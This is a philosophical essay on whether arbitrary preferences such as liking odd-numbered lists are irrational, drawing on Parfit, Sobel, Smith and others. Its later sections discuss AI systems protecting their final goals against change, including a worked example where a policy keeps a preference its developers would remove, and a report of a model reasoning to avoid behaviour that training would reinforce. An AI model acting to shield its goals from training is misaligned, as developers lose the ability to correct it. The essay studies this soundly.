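Sobel fills the gap with his Reasons Transfer Principle: if someone will later have a reason to get something, she has a reason now to help make it possible. During the agony, she will have a reason to be free of it, so she has a reason now to prevent it, whether or not she cares about it yet.

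Heathwood objected that anyone who counts future desires gives up Williams's link between reasons and what could motivate a person now. Sobel borrows a reply from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. Williams required only that a reason be able to motivate someone who deliberates soundly. If sound deliberation includes caring about one's later reasons, those reasons will motivate anyone who deliberates soundly. One can't use Williams's test to decide what sound deliberation includes, because one must already know that to apply the test.

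Parfit allows desire-based theorists to appeal to procedural requirements, but not to requirements to care about particular things, so on his view they can use the transfer principle only if it is procedural. Sobel argues that it is, because it gives no guidance until a person comes to care about something for no good reason, and then applies in the same way whatever she cares about. In conversation, Parfit suggested to him that a procedural requirement may govern what goes into deliberation, such as accurate information, but not what comes out of it. Sobel answers that everyone regards transitivity as procedural, even though it restricts what comes out. Michael Smith offers a different defence, that indifference to future Tuesdays is arbitrary, but Parfit thinks this is also unavailable to desire-based theorists.

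The comparison with transitivity is limited. A person with circular preferences has a conflict among her present attitudes, and she can resolve it by giving up any one of them. Parfit's person has no such conflict, because she doesn't dislike the agony yet. The transfer principle also doesn't let her choose what to change. It gives her a reason to prevent the agony even if her present attitudes are fully consistent.

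A principle can be neutral about what people want without being procedural, because it can still include a substantial claim about whose desires matter, or when. One example is the principle that if anyone will have a reason to get something, everyone now has a reason to help her get it. This principle is just as neutral about what is worth wanting, but it requires people to care about the aims of everyone on earth, which is more than a rule of procedure.

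Nagel once suggested that any good argument for considering the concerns of a person's whole life, and not just her present ones, would also support considering everybody else's. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit had used the same analogy between times and people in the opposite direction, to argue against the theory that each person should do whatever is best for herself over her whole life. He argued that if a reason can be one for me without being one for you, it can also be one for me now without being one for me later. Someone deciding what to do asks what *I* should do *now*, and it isn't clear why a theory should give special treatment to only one of these words.

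Sobel answers that people last through time. If a creature existed only for a moment, its reasons would depend on its concerns at that moment. But we persist, so our reasons should reflect our concerns at all times, and other people's concerns aren't ours in the same way. Shemmer objects that this doesn't follow, because your birthday in ten years is as much yours as this year's, yet you needn't celebrate both today.

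Shemmer is right that lasting through time doesn't settle which of your concerns should count today. The transfer principle is therefore best seen as a modest demand to care about one particular thing, your own later reasons. This is very plausible, but it isn't procedural in the way transitivity is.

If the principle is incompatible with subjectivism, Sobel says, subjectivists should keep the principle and stop calling their view subjectivism. All their reasons would still come from concerns they have no reason to have, together with a rule for serving those concerns over time. The agony argument is no objection to this theory, and it would give no more grounds for criticizing odd tastes than the original did.

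### Which later desires count

Shemmer also thinks the transfer principle has implausible results. Suppose you will one day lose all your intellectual interests and devote yourself to making money. You see nothing wrong with such a life, but you can't see its attraction now. The principle oddly implies that you must already start working on your later self's fortune.

People also differ widely in how much weight they give to later reasons. If there were one correct weight, most people would be irrational. Uncertainty about the future might explain some of the variation, but Shemmer points out that people rarely mention it and instead talk about how much they care. This objection is weaker than the example of the fortune, because Sobel's principle doesn't specify any weight. Everyone could have some reason to prevent their future agony even if no formula determines how strong that reason is.

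Shemmer's alternative, Future Looking Subjectivism, keeps present desires as the only basic source of reasons but explains why later desires often seem binding too. Temptation and social pressure can mislead people about what they care about. Suppose Ilya is planning a road trip with friends. He expects them to urge him to drive faster, and knows that under pressure he will underestimate how much an accident would matter to him. He therefore decides to treat his future reasons as very important and to give less weight to any desire that conflicts with this policy, even if he has hours at the wheel to reconsider it.

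Shemmer compares such a policy to a constitution. If changing a rule takes two-thirds of the votes instead of half, each vote for change has three-quarters of its usual weight. Similarly, a strong enough set of present desires could still override Ilya's policy.

This describes Ilya well, but it doesn't help Parfit's person. Ilya's policy has authority because it protects what he cares about now. If someone doesn't care about her future agony, such a policy has nothing to protect. Shemmer accepts that future reasons have authority only for some people, some of the time. Anyone who was sure of the fourth premise will be as dissatisfied with this as with Street's answer.

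Sobel also has to explain why later desires count but abandoned ones don't, such as a six-year-old's wish to ride a roller coaster at fifty. He suggests that perhaps a desire is a basic source of reasons only if it is for something at the time of the desire. Shemmer replies that most of our desires are about the future, even ordinary ones like wanting to dance tonight or have ice cream for dessert. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* takes the stricter view that only present desires count, including those about the future. It counts even Nagel's example of a short-lived desire to eat a persimmon tomorrow, which Nagel thought was clearly irrational.

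Another problem is that a person's future desires depend on what she does. Lin (2017), in *Future Desires, the Agony Argument, and Subjectivism about Reasons*, argued that to escape the agony argument by counting future desires, desire-based theorists must accept an otherwise implausible view about which ones count.

Someone who prevents her own future agony will never have the desire to be out of it. A theory that counted only the desires she will actually have would therefore imply that she had no reason to prevent it. Suppose the theory instead counts every desire she would have if she acted in one way or another. Then if a month with a certain editor would give a rater a passion for lists of seven, she would already have a reason to collect such lists, even if she never intends to meet the editor. Sobel admits that he does not yet have an answer for desires that a person may or may not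 develop, such as a desire to paint.

Lin has since become more hopeful. In *Philosopher Spotlight (2021)*, he says that the paper he published on the subject in 2020 proposes a solution, and that theories that count future desires have significant advantages over those that count only present ones. He also extends the solution to some theories based on what people would want if suitably idealised, because these face a similar problem.

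### Whether odd lists are like Tuesdays

The rater who likes lists of five faces nothing like a painful Tuesday. If she chooses five steps over an equally good four, she won't wish the next day that she had chosen four. The transfer principle gives her a present reason only where she will have a later one, so it gives her none here. Shemmer's policies would only protect her from misjudging what she already cares about. Solving Lin's problem wouldn't give her a reason either, because her choice frustrates no later desire. So the replies that preserve a reason to avoid agony give her no reason to give up her liking for lists of five.

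The transfer principle may even support acting on the rater's preference for odd-numbered lists. If she will still like them on Saturday, she has some reason today to find a five-step recipe for Saturday's dinner. If she expects to lose this preference, she may have a reason to avoid permanent choices based on it, such as having her favourite five-step recipes engraved on the kitchen wall, but she can still enjoy her lists in the meantime.

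A value-based theorist could still say that being odd is no better a reason for preferring a list than being on a Tuesday is for preferring a pain. That is true if the rater gets nothing out of the oddness. But Parfit's argument also relies on the man choosing the *worse* pain. If he used Tuesdays only to decide between two equally painful operations, he would lose nothing, and it would be hard to see why that was irrational. Similarly, a rater who uses oddness only to choose between equally good lists never ends up with a worse one.

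A bonus of 0.8 can do more than break ties. It can favour router instructions with a pointless fifth step. If the rater wants the instructions for herself and doesn't enjoy the extra step, she is choosing worse instructions because they have five steps, which is the Tuesday man's mistake on a very small scale. If she enjoys the five steps enough to make up for the nuisance, her choice is more like taking a cold shower.

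In both cases, whether Parfit could criticise her depends on what she gives up and what she gets in return. He might object to how much weight she gives to oddness without objecting to her liking for it. She could answer his objection by choosing the better list whenever there is one, and still prefer a list of five to a list of four when the two are equally good.

The hardest case for Parfit is a rater who enjoys nothing about odd-numbered lists and loses nothing by choosing them, but wants them anyway. By his rule, her desire is irrational if such lists are in no respect worth wanting. But he accepts the desire for parsley on the moon, and she might say that she too simply likes the idea. Perhaps hers is a poor whim, like wanting parsley in the sea. Even then, as with the radio man, lacking a reason for her desire doesn't give her a reason to lose it.

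When the instructions are for someone else, the padding inconveniences the user rather than the rater's later self, so no principle about her later reasons could require her to leave out the fifth step.

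## Whether being a rational agent rules out arbitrary aims

Desire-based theorists see nothing wrong in itself with liking odd-numbered lists, and value-based theorists can fault the preference only by claiming that a list's being odd-numbered isn't worth wanting. Some philosophers take a middle position, that reason can criticise what people want for its own sake, but by standards that come from reasoning or agency rather than from independent facts about what is worth wanting. If they are right, someone could show a rater that her preference is at fault without first proving that what she wants is worthless.

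Michael Smith has defended two versions of this position, thirty years apart. The first implies that the rater's liking is a fault, but he has since concluded that the argument for it fails.

### What every rational person would want

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith argued that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. Strandberg (2024), in *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments*, describes a fully rational person as someone who has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. Correct deliberation includes imagining the facts properly, wanting the means to one's ends, and making one's desires coherent and unified.

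Unity requires more than consistency. Suppose a rater likes lists of five, vases with three tulips, and group photos with someone in the centre. These preferences don't conflict, but if she realises that she likes things to have a middle, one general preference replaces all three. People who argue about moral principles try to unify their judgements in the same way, and Smith thought there was the same pressure to unify some intrinsic desires.

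A preference for lists with an odd number of items meets this standard fairly well, because it applies to every list. A rater who liked lists of five, seven and eleven items but not nine would have more to explain. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, stresses that people's desires can differ greatly without lacking generality, coherence or unity.

In 1994 he therefore added a further test, that everyone whose desires are immune to criticism would share them. He applied this test to every possible being with such desires, not only to actual people. Even if everyone alive wanted only as much pleasure as possible, that would be an accident, since there could have been people who wanted something else. He thought that without this convergence nobody would have any normative reasons. Strandberg quotes his 1997 remark that "arbitrariness, as such, always undermines normativity".

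The rater's liking fails this test, because we can easily imagine an ideal reasoner who doesn't care how many items a list has. But Smith expected the non-moral desires that everyone shared to be variations on a desire to satisfy whatever intrinsic desires one happens to have. If he was right, a rater who wanted odd lists would still have a reason to choose them, even though the lists would not be desirable in themselves.

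### Whether "arbitrary" already assumes reasons

Smith's *Desires, values, reasons, and the dualism of practical reason* (2009) defends desire-based accounts of reasons against Parfit. It argues that a man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays draws an arbitrary line, so his desires are less coherent and unified than those of someone who cares about pain on every day. If so, a desire-based theorist could criticise him without claiming that pain is worth avoiding regardless of what anyone wants.

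Parfit answers, in a passage Sobel quotes, that a preference is arbitrary only when nothing about the two options gives us a reason to have it. To explain why it is arbitrary to care less about an ordeal because it falls on a Tuesday, but not arbitrary to prefer a less painful ordeal, we have to claim that the pain gives us a reason for our preference and the day doesn't. Parfit says desire-based theorists can't make these claims, because both are about reasons that come from the object of the preference, and these theorists deny that such reasons exist.

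Sobel thinks this begs the question. Suppose the fact that someone will later hate an agony gives her a reason now to want to avoid it. That reason comes from a fact about the agony, so it counts as object-given by Parfit's definition, yet it depends entirely on a desire. But this doesn't rescue the charge of arbitrariness. Sobel relies instead on his principle that the reasons we will have later give us reasons now.

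Parfit seems to be right about the charge itself. The Tuesday man makes an exception, but so does a mother who cares more about her own children than about other people's, and few would call hers arbitrary. To explain the difference, we have to say which distinctions are worth drawing, so the charge is not as neutral as it looks. Broome's argument about how finely to describe outcomes required the same thing.

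Smith has two later replies. In the 2024 paper, he says that Parfit shows at best that *some* intrinsic desires face no pressure towards generality and unity. In *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, he denies that reasons for desires are too basic to explain. Following the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, he suggests that a desire is correct if its object is desirable, just as trust is correct if the person trusted is trustworthy. Dizziness can't be correct or incorrect. A reason for a desire is then evidence that its object is desirable. On this view, a reason to like odd lists would have to be evidence that they are desirable. Smith explains desirability by what an ideal agent would want, so the dispute depends on what ideal agents are like.

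### Why the first argument failed

Smith now thinks that his 1994 argument for convergence was circular. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, modeled on Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each considers the other's premises carefully and finds satisfying grounds to reject them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, while Shcanlon concludes that morality consists of principles people can justify to one another. Their desires follow these conclusions and so don't converge.

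If ideal reasoners agree, at most one of these disagreeing reasoners can be ideal. We can't pick out the one who started from true premises about what is desirable, because the theory was supposed to derive those truths from what ideal reasoners agree on. In 1994 Smith tried to exclude reasoners who showed arrogance or groupthink, but he now admits that he couldn't identify them without first assuming who was right.

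Two equally careful raters could end up with different preferences, one still fond of odd numbers and the other indifferent. We couldn't tell from how they reasoned which of them was ideal.

### Smith's argument from agency

The new argument belongs to a family called constitutivism. Katsafanas (2018), in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, describes this as the view that we can justify some normative claims by showing that agents commit themselves to them simply by acting. Smith starts from something he thinks each of us can know by reflection alone, that we exist and are agents. Even asking what we can know is something we do because we want an answer. From there he reasons in these steps:

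1. An agent forms beliefs about how to get what it wants and acts on them. Some kinds of thing come with their own standard of success. A good parasite is one that is good at feeding off its host, and a good agent is one that is good at acting on its desires and knowledge. No moral assumption has entered yet.
2. The best possible agents do what they have most reason to do, and they do it robustly, meaning that they would still do it if circumstances were different.
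3. If two theories of reasons explain as much and assume as little as each other, the better one is the one whose ideal agents are more robust.
4. On the Humean theory, an ideal agent has general, coherent and unified desires, full knowledge of how to satisfy them, and self-control. But what she wants now may conflict with what she will want later, so she may ruin her own future chances. Other people may also get in her way. The Humean can imagine a world where none of this happens, but she would be only a small change away from failure.
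5. Suppose instead that an agent is open to criticism unless she has two further desires. One is that all agents have the capacity to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires. The other is that she not interfere with anyone's doing so, unless satisfying their desires would itself require interference. Suppose too that ideal agents live among other ideal agents.
6. These agents are more robust. If one of them stopped caring about her later self, she could recognise this as a fault and use self-control to act well anyway. If her neighbours stopped caring about her, they could do the same.
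7. This theory is therefore better than the Humean one, and everyone has a reason to help others and not to interfere with them, whatever else they want.

Self-control can be quite ordinary. In Smith's example, a man pinches himself whenever he notices that he isn't most inclined to do what he thinks best, and the pain makes him most inclined to do it.

Every ideal agent must have the two desires in step 5. Her other intrinsic desires can be completely arbitrary, since she would be no less ideal without them. Smith says he was wrong to worry about this arbitrariness in 1994, because it allows us to choose different lives.

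The argument is weakest where it relies on robustness. If all ideal agents wanted only to sit still, very little could stop them, but that hardly shows that sitting still is all anyone has reason to do. Smith could answer that such agents barely use the capacities that make them agents. He would then have to say how much use of those capacities is worth giving up for reliability.

It is also unclear why robustness requires an agent to care about strangers. She is protected by their desire not to interfere with her, not by her desire not to interfere with them. Smith responds by making ideal agents part of an ideal community, but a Humean might object that this is much like the good luck Smith criticises in step 4. His best answer is that ideal neighbours would correct their own lapses, although they could do so only while they kept their self-control. He claims only that his ideal agents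 are less fragile than the Humean's, and postpones the argument that no other theory does even better.

### Why care about being an agent?

In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) raised the best-known objection to constitutivism. The rules of chess specify how to play, but not whether to play chess or a slightly different game. Similarly, even if every agent must have certain aims, someone could say that she is happy to be a "shmagent", which is much like an agent but lacks those aims. Enoch argues that the aims of agents have no authority over her unless she has a reason to be an agent. He later argued in *Constitutivism* that Smith's version is distinctive but still open to this objection.

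A common reply is that nobody can stand outside agency, because anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already deliberating as one. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that philosophers on both sides have misunderstood where agency's norm gets its authority, and so have overestimated the objection. Hanson (2024), in *How and When to be a Constitutivist*, thinks the objection fails entirely for norms of belief and loses much of its force for moral norms.

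The most convincing reply is in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, which argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. Residents of a town can likewise owe it taxes even if they have no particular reason to live there.

But this doesn't help Smith with people who are agents but fall short of his ideal. A parasite that kills its host too quickly is a poor parasite, but we don't usually think this gives it a reason to improve. Smith would say that human agents differ from parasites because they can recognise reasons, and that having a reason to do something just *is* a matter of one's ideal counterpart wanting one to do it. Anyone who doubts that she should care what her ideal counterpart wants will doubt that definition too.

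### Critics in the same issue

The journal that published Smith's 2024 paper also published several critics. They mostly discuss the 1994 book, but some of their points are relevant to the new view.

Strandberg doubts that reasons, on Smith's account, are independent of what people happen to want. In one of Smith's examples, you have just suffered a humiliating defeat at squash. Your fully rational self would shake your opponent's hand, but would advise you to leave because you might hit him with your racket. A calmer player in the same situation would get different advice, so what each has reason to do depends on their actual desires. Smith could count those desires as part of the situation, though Strandberg finds this strained. Counting them seems natural enough for a rater who can't stop padding her lists. Her fully rational self might tell her to let a colleague write the instructions,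 even if the colleague's would tell him to write them.

Nathan Howard points out that "wanting the same thing" is ambiguous. Two runners who both want to win have the same kind of desire, but a different outcome would satisfy each runner. He suggests that ideal agents converge on first-personal aims of this sort. Smith's second required desire has this form, since each agent wants not to interfere *herself*.

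Frank Jackson objects to the requirement of full information. In his example, a doctor, Jane, has three drugs. Drug B would probably cure her patient partly. Of A and C, one would cure him and the other would kill him, but she can't tell which. A is in fact the cure, so a fully informed Jane would want to give A, but Jackson thinks that without that information she ought to give B. In a 2024 paper, Smith separates what the facts give us reason to do from what it makes sense to do given our expectations, but still explains the second by multiplying the probability of each outcome by how desirable it would be to an ideal agent.

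Joshua Gert disagrees with Smith about how much moral reasons weigh. Smith once accepted that a person could rationally choose either side in some conflicts between morality and self-interest, but he now holds that the moral reasons against a morally forbidden act always outweigh all the reasons for it. Gert prefers the view that acting morally is always rationally permissible but not always rationally required. On that view, a rater who knowingly made a stranger's instructions worse to please herself might be acting wrongly without being irrational.

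### Korsgaard, Markovits and Walden

Other constitutivists and their allies draw different conclusions about what agency requires. According to Walden's *Practical Reason Not as Such* (2018), Christine Korsgaard thinks that anyone who uses practical reason must value humanity and accept Kant's Categorical Imperative, from which particular duties follow. Street thinks practical reason by itself commits us to little. But even Korsgaard's conclusion wouldn't obviously count against odd lists, because someone can value humanity and still like fives.

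Julia Markovits, in *Moral Reason* (2014), comes closer to objecting to arbitrary aims as such. *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?* (Sobel 2016) reconstructs her argument, which starts from the premise that we take the things we value after rational deliberation to give us reasons. Markovits finds it arbitrary and dogmatic to have many unconnected ends with no deeper account of why they matter. An example would be someone who says it is just a fact that valuing pomegranates gives her a reason to eat them, and just another fact that valuing Parcheesi gives her a reason to play it. On Markovits's own account, things matter because they matter to us, and we matter. Other people matter in the same way, so their ends give us reasons too.

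Sobel replies that being unsystematic isn't the same as contradicting oneself. There is also a simpler account that connects all of a person's ends: what each person rationally values gives *that person* reasons. This account doesn't rank anyone's values above anyone else's, and it gives a person a reason to serve other people's ends only if doing so serves something she rationally values.

He also doubts that Markovits and Smith can treat a demand for unity as merely procedural. He thinks a good procedure should bring out what a person really cares about. For example, telling a rater that editors proofread every list shows whether she wanted odd numbers or accuracy. If she dropped her preference for odd numbers only because it didn't fit with her other preferences, she would lose something she cared about. Markovits's own conclusion protects harmless oddities, since it implies that the rater's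 lists matter because she does.

Walden thinks both sides overlook parts of an agent that are neither universal features of reason nor particular values, such as having a certain kind of body or having absorbed a society's customs. Suppose Igor belongs to an honour culture and someone insults him. Intuitively, he has a reason to demand a duel. But a duel isn't strictly necessary to save his honour, because he could humiliate his enemy with a brilliant prank or persuade everyone that duelling is barbaric. Walden answers that Igor's culture has shaped which options he can seriously consider, and that a duel is the only one of those that would save his honour.

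On this view, an editor at a magazine where everyone writes odd lists might have reasons that an outsider lacks. But Walden says that if Igor were the only person who had ever queued, he would be indulging a private caprice rather than following a norm. The same applies to a rater's idiosyncratic liking for odd lists, so any reason it gives her must come from her own values. Walden's argument doesn't show that she should stop valuing odd lists.

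### A limit on how strong the preference may be

If Smith's argument from agency fails, it gives the rater no reason to drop her preference. Even if it succeeds, she may keep the preference, but she has to balance it against the desires to help and not to interfere. When two lists are equally good for everyone, she can choose the odd one. She can even wish that everybody else wrote odd lists, but they needn't go along with that wish, because she could satisfy it only by interfering with them.

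The router instructions are different, because Smith's second desire covers interference with people's knowledge of how to get what they want, and that is exactly what instructions provide. A pointless fifth step interferes only slightly, but a false one could leave the user without a working router. Let h(x) be 1 if an answer gets in the user's way and 0 otherwise, and let w be how much the rater cares about that, beyond the quality of the answer. Her utility function becomes

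u(x) = q(x) + 0.8 · o(x) − w · h(x)

The padded five-step answer now has a utility of 2.3 − w, and the four-step answer still has 2.0, so she will choose four steps if w is greater than 0.3. When lists are equally good and none of them inconveniences anyone, the 0.8 term still determines which one she chooses.

Smith says only that the required desires must be "suitably strong". He admits that his argument leaves their weights very vague, and expects further philosophy and agreed social rules to make them more precise. So his argument can't establish that w has to be above 0.3. But it limits how strong the rater's liking for odd lists can be relative to her concern for others. If her bonus for odd lists were 800, w would have to exceed 799.5 before she stopped padding the instructions. She could meet Smith's demand by caring far more about the user or far less about odd numbers, without becoming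 indifferent to odd numbers.

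## Whether an AI system would drop the preference by itself

People often have a reason to do something without being motivated to do it, so an AI system that prefers odd-numbered lists might keep writing them even if there were a decisive reason against that preference.

A system could also drop the preference without having a reason to. Developers can train a habit out of a policy without giving it an argument, and a policy may change what it writes because it predicts that its output will be scored differently. Whether a capable system would drop the preference unprompted is therefore a question about how policies and the agents built on them behave, not about reward models. Much of the debate is about which other traits come with intelligence.

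### Intelligence and final goals

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. It implies that a brilliant machine might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build a machine with a simple goal like this than one with human values.

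The thesis depends on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A good method of searching for plans works whatever the goal. He therefore says that Parfit's man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays need not be unintelligent, and takes no position on whether he is irrational. The man may lack some sensitivity to reasons that a fully rational agent would have, but he could still be excellent at scheduling his surgery. An agent that likes odd lists could be just as capable.

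Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate action would support the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. An extremely intelligent agent might also never form those beliefs, or might work so differently from us that it has nothing like beliefs and desires.

He allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Neither exception affects a taste for odd numbers. But the thesis is only about which agents are possible, so it implies that a very capable system could keep preferring odd lists. Showing that it would do so requires a separate argument.

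### Why an agent would protect its goals

Bostrom's second argument is that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later. Its present goals therefore give it a reason to prevent changes to them. This applies only to final goals, since an agent will readily change its subgoals when it finds a better way to achieve its final ones.

Imagine a policy whose final goal is to write good answers, with a bonus of 0.8 whenever a list is odd. If it keeps this goal, all its lists will be odd, and because it sometimes adds filler to make them so, their average quality will be 5. If it drops the preference, quality will rise to 5.1, and half its lists will still be odd by chance. By its current goal, the two futures are worth

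keep: 5 + 0.8 = 5.8

drop: 5.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 5.5

So the policy keeps the preference. Developers who care only about quality would compare 5 with 5.1 and favor the change, and so would the changed policy. But the policy has to decide before the change, using its current goal. It will drop the preference only if it gets something worth more than 0.3 by that goal in return. For example, if the developers offered a search tool that would raise the quality of its answers by a further 0.4, dropping the preference would be worth 5.9 by that goal.

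The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Without an outside offer, dropping the preference changes only which answers the policy writes, and it could already write those answers. If they served its current goal better, a competent policy would be writing them. An agent like this can therefore gain by changing a final goal only if having the goal has effects apart from the choices it leads to. Parfit calls reasons based on such effects state-given.

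Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might change its final goals, and all of them fit this description. One is social signalling. If others can see an agent's goals, they may refuse to deal with it because they don't trust it to keep its side of a bargain. The agent could then make keeping its commitments a final goal and let others check that it has. Similarly, a policy might give up odd lists because publishers avoid writers with known quirks.

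Other agents may also have preferences about an agent's goals, and the agent could have reason to satisfy or frustrate them. The developers' offer of a search tool is an example. Or the agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. In the last situation, storing a goal takes resources worth more than the goal itself. If only one answer in a thousand contains a list, the odd-number preference is worth an average of 0.0003 per answer to the policy, so the policy should delete the preference if storing it takes resources worth more than that.

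A policy with the further goal of having no arbitrary preferences would come closest to revising this one for the reason a critic would give, that it is arbitrary. But in Bostrom's view, intelligence doesn't give a policy that goal.

The argument describes an agent that knows its goals and compares possible futures. Bostrom suggests that people often let their values drift because they don't know precisely what those values are, and a language model may be in the same position. Training also changes a policy without giving it a choice, so the policy could protect its preference only by foreseeing how training will affect it and acting accordingly.

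There is some evidence of such foresight. In *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model*, OpenAI reports that during reinforcement learning, a model sometimes considered how its actions might shape the behaviour of future models. In some cases it avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, asked for outputs to be left out of training, or asked for a negative reward. A system would need this foresight to protect its goals, but it could also use it to help its developers. The requests for a negative reward look more like help than resistance.

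### Whether intelligence includes questioning one's goals

Bostrom's definition of intelligence leaves out people's ability to reflect on their goals. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, point out that someone raised to count grains of sand could reflect on this goal and give it up. They accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve given goals. But warnings about superintelligence usually concern general intelligence, meaning machines that far exceed humans in virtually every domain, including thinking about what is worth pursuing.

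Müller and Cannon ask what would stop a machine from revising a bizarre goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, or it might be able to but never do so. It might reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them without acting on the new ones. They think all these suggestions conflict with the fact that people do reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

In his reply, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals, though he thinks it is unclear how often it would. He also agrees that it would act on whatever goals it ended up with, since an AI system's goals just are what it acts to achieve. But he expects it to revise its goals only in special cases, because it would judge any new goal by its current one. A machine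 whose goal is to maximise paperclips would decide whether to switch to preserving ecosystems by working out which goal would lead to more paperclips.

In one of Häggström's special cases, a more powerful AI system promises the paperclip maximiser a mountain of paperclips if it switches its goal to preserving ecosystems, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if it refuses. The maximiser gives up its goal because doing so will lead to more paperclips.

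The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip-maximising machine couldn't look beyond its narrow goal and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been simply to maximise paperclips, but something like maximising them until a worthier goal turned up.

This answer protects the theory but makes it somewhat less useful. If any system that revises its final goal turns out to have had a different one all along, developers can't use the theory to predict which systems will revise. A policy that prefers odd lists would write the same lists today as one that prefers them only until it finds something worthier.

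In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung argues that Müller and Cannon's challenge confuses being able to reason about goals with being motivated to change them. A superintelligent machine might write the best ethics papers in the world without caring about doing what they recommend. Similarly, a policy might explain perfectly why the number of items in a list doesn't matter and still write a list of five items.

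Dung also considers the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond properly to evidence and learning to respond properly to ethical considerations may depend on each other. Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, a machine that became very capable would probably become ethically responsive too. Dung again replies that moral understanding is different from moral motivation. But this reply seems less effective against Railton, because responding properly to ethical considerations could include being moved by them. Whether the two kinds of responsiveness develop together is then partly an empirical question.

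People revise goals they seem to hold for their own sake, so Dung has to explain why machines might not. One suggestion is that our real final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This doesn't settle much about a preference for odd lists, because if a human taste for odd numbers doesn't count as a final goal when people can outgrow it, a policy's taste might not count either.

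Dung also suggests that machines may differ from us, because their training sets their goals separately from their abilities. Reinforcement learning can make a system excellent at earning almost any reward, including meaningless ones. Game-playing systems have learned to move in circles endlessly because it earned points. Dung accepts that nobody knows whether the much broader abilities of a superintelligence could also be trained with almost any reward. But a bonus for lists with an odd number of items is unlikely to prevent a system from learning those abilities, since it can learn chemistry or law while writing its notes in lists of five.

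### The argument from moral realism

If there are objective moral truths, as moral realists believe, a system might judge its goals by those truths rather than by the goals themselves. Häggström points out that this also requires that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn these truths, and that knowing them compels it to act on them. The second requirement is a strong form of moral internalism, the view that moral judgement and motivation necessarily go together.

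Häggström calls this set of claims the Moral Realism Tall Order. He doubts it but admits that, if true, it would defeat most of his argument. In his answer to Lindenfors, he assumed that a machine can have a stable goal of maximising paperclips, but the Tall Order implies that a sufficiently intelligent machine can't.

Moral realism and internalism, the two main parts of the package, both have many supporters. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. They were split on internalism, with 41% for it and 45% against. Dung adds that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so fewer philosophers may accept both views than one would expect from these figures.

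Many internalists also hold only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine may be neither. Dung argues that even strong internalism doesn't predict good behaviour. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and never feel inclined to follow it. Strong internalists can accept that she could exist, but they say she isn't making a genuine moral judgement when she calls lying wrong. They could say the same about a machine that calls killing wrong while turning everyone into paperclips, so internalism affects how we describe the machine but not what it does.

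A realist could reply that a machine incapable of genuine moral judgement doesn't surpass humans in every domain, and so isn't superintelligent. That may be the correct use of "superintelligent", but such a machine could still outperform people at everything else, and Dung's argument gives no reason to expect it to drop its goals.

Even if the Tall Order held, it might not remove a preference for lists with an odd number of items. Moral truths could well forbid padding a stranger's router instructions to reach an odd number, but they are less likely to settle which of two equally good lists to write. Häggström notes that the true morality might allow arbitrary tiebreakers. Perfectly moral machines could then end up with different goals, and one of them could use odd numbers to break ties.

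He also credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with the idea that these views are two extremes. If a machine's goals change as it reflects and eventually become stable, the orthogonality thesis implies that almost any goals could be the final ones, and the Tall Order implies that only one set could be. The truth could lie in between, with a limited number of stable sets of goals. Developers would then have to find out whether their system's starting point leads to a set they can accept.

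### A system that wants what its raters want

A system can drop a preference without access to moral truths if its goal leaves that preference open from the start. Dung mentions one such proposal, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which uses inverse reinforcement learning. The system tries to infer what people want from what they do, instead of optimising a fixed reward function that developers specify.

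Suppose a system aims to write what its raters want but isn't sure whether they prefer lists with an odd number of items. It starts with a 30% probability that they do. If so, they would choose the odd list in 69% of pairs that differ only in the number of items. Otherwise they would choose it half the time. The system then sees them judge 20 of these pairs and choose the odd list in 10.

One choice of an odd list followed by one choice of an even list has a probability of 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.214 if the raters care, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if they don't. The 20 choices contain ten of each kind, so the ratio of the two probabilities for the whole record is

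(0.214 / 0.25)¹⁰ ≈ 0.21

The starting odds that the raters care were 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Multiplying by 0.21 gives odds of 0.09, which correspond to a probability of 0.09/1.09, or about 8%.

If an odd list is worth an extra 0.8 to raters who care, seeing the choices lowers the expected value of making a list odd from 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to about 0.07. The system would previously have added a filler step that made an answer worse by 0.1, but now it leaves the step out. It still chooses odd over even when two lists are equally good, but only because it started with no probability assigned to raters preferring even lists. If it had started with equal probabilities for the two preferences, they would cancel out.

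Bostrom's argument about goal protection doesn't rule out the system dropping the preference, because its final goal hasn't changed. The system is like the rater who liked odd lists because she thought editors proofread only those. In both cases, a belief changed and the preference that depended on it disappeared. The system's goal also gives it a reason to look for evidence that it is wrong about the raters.

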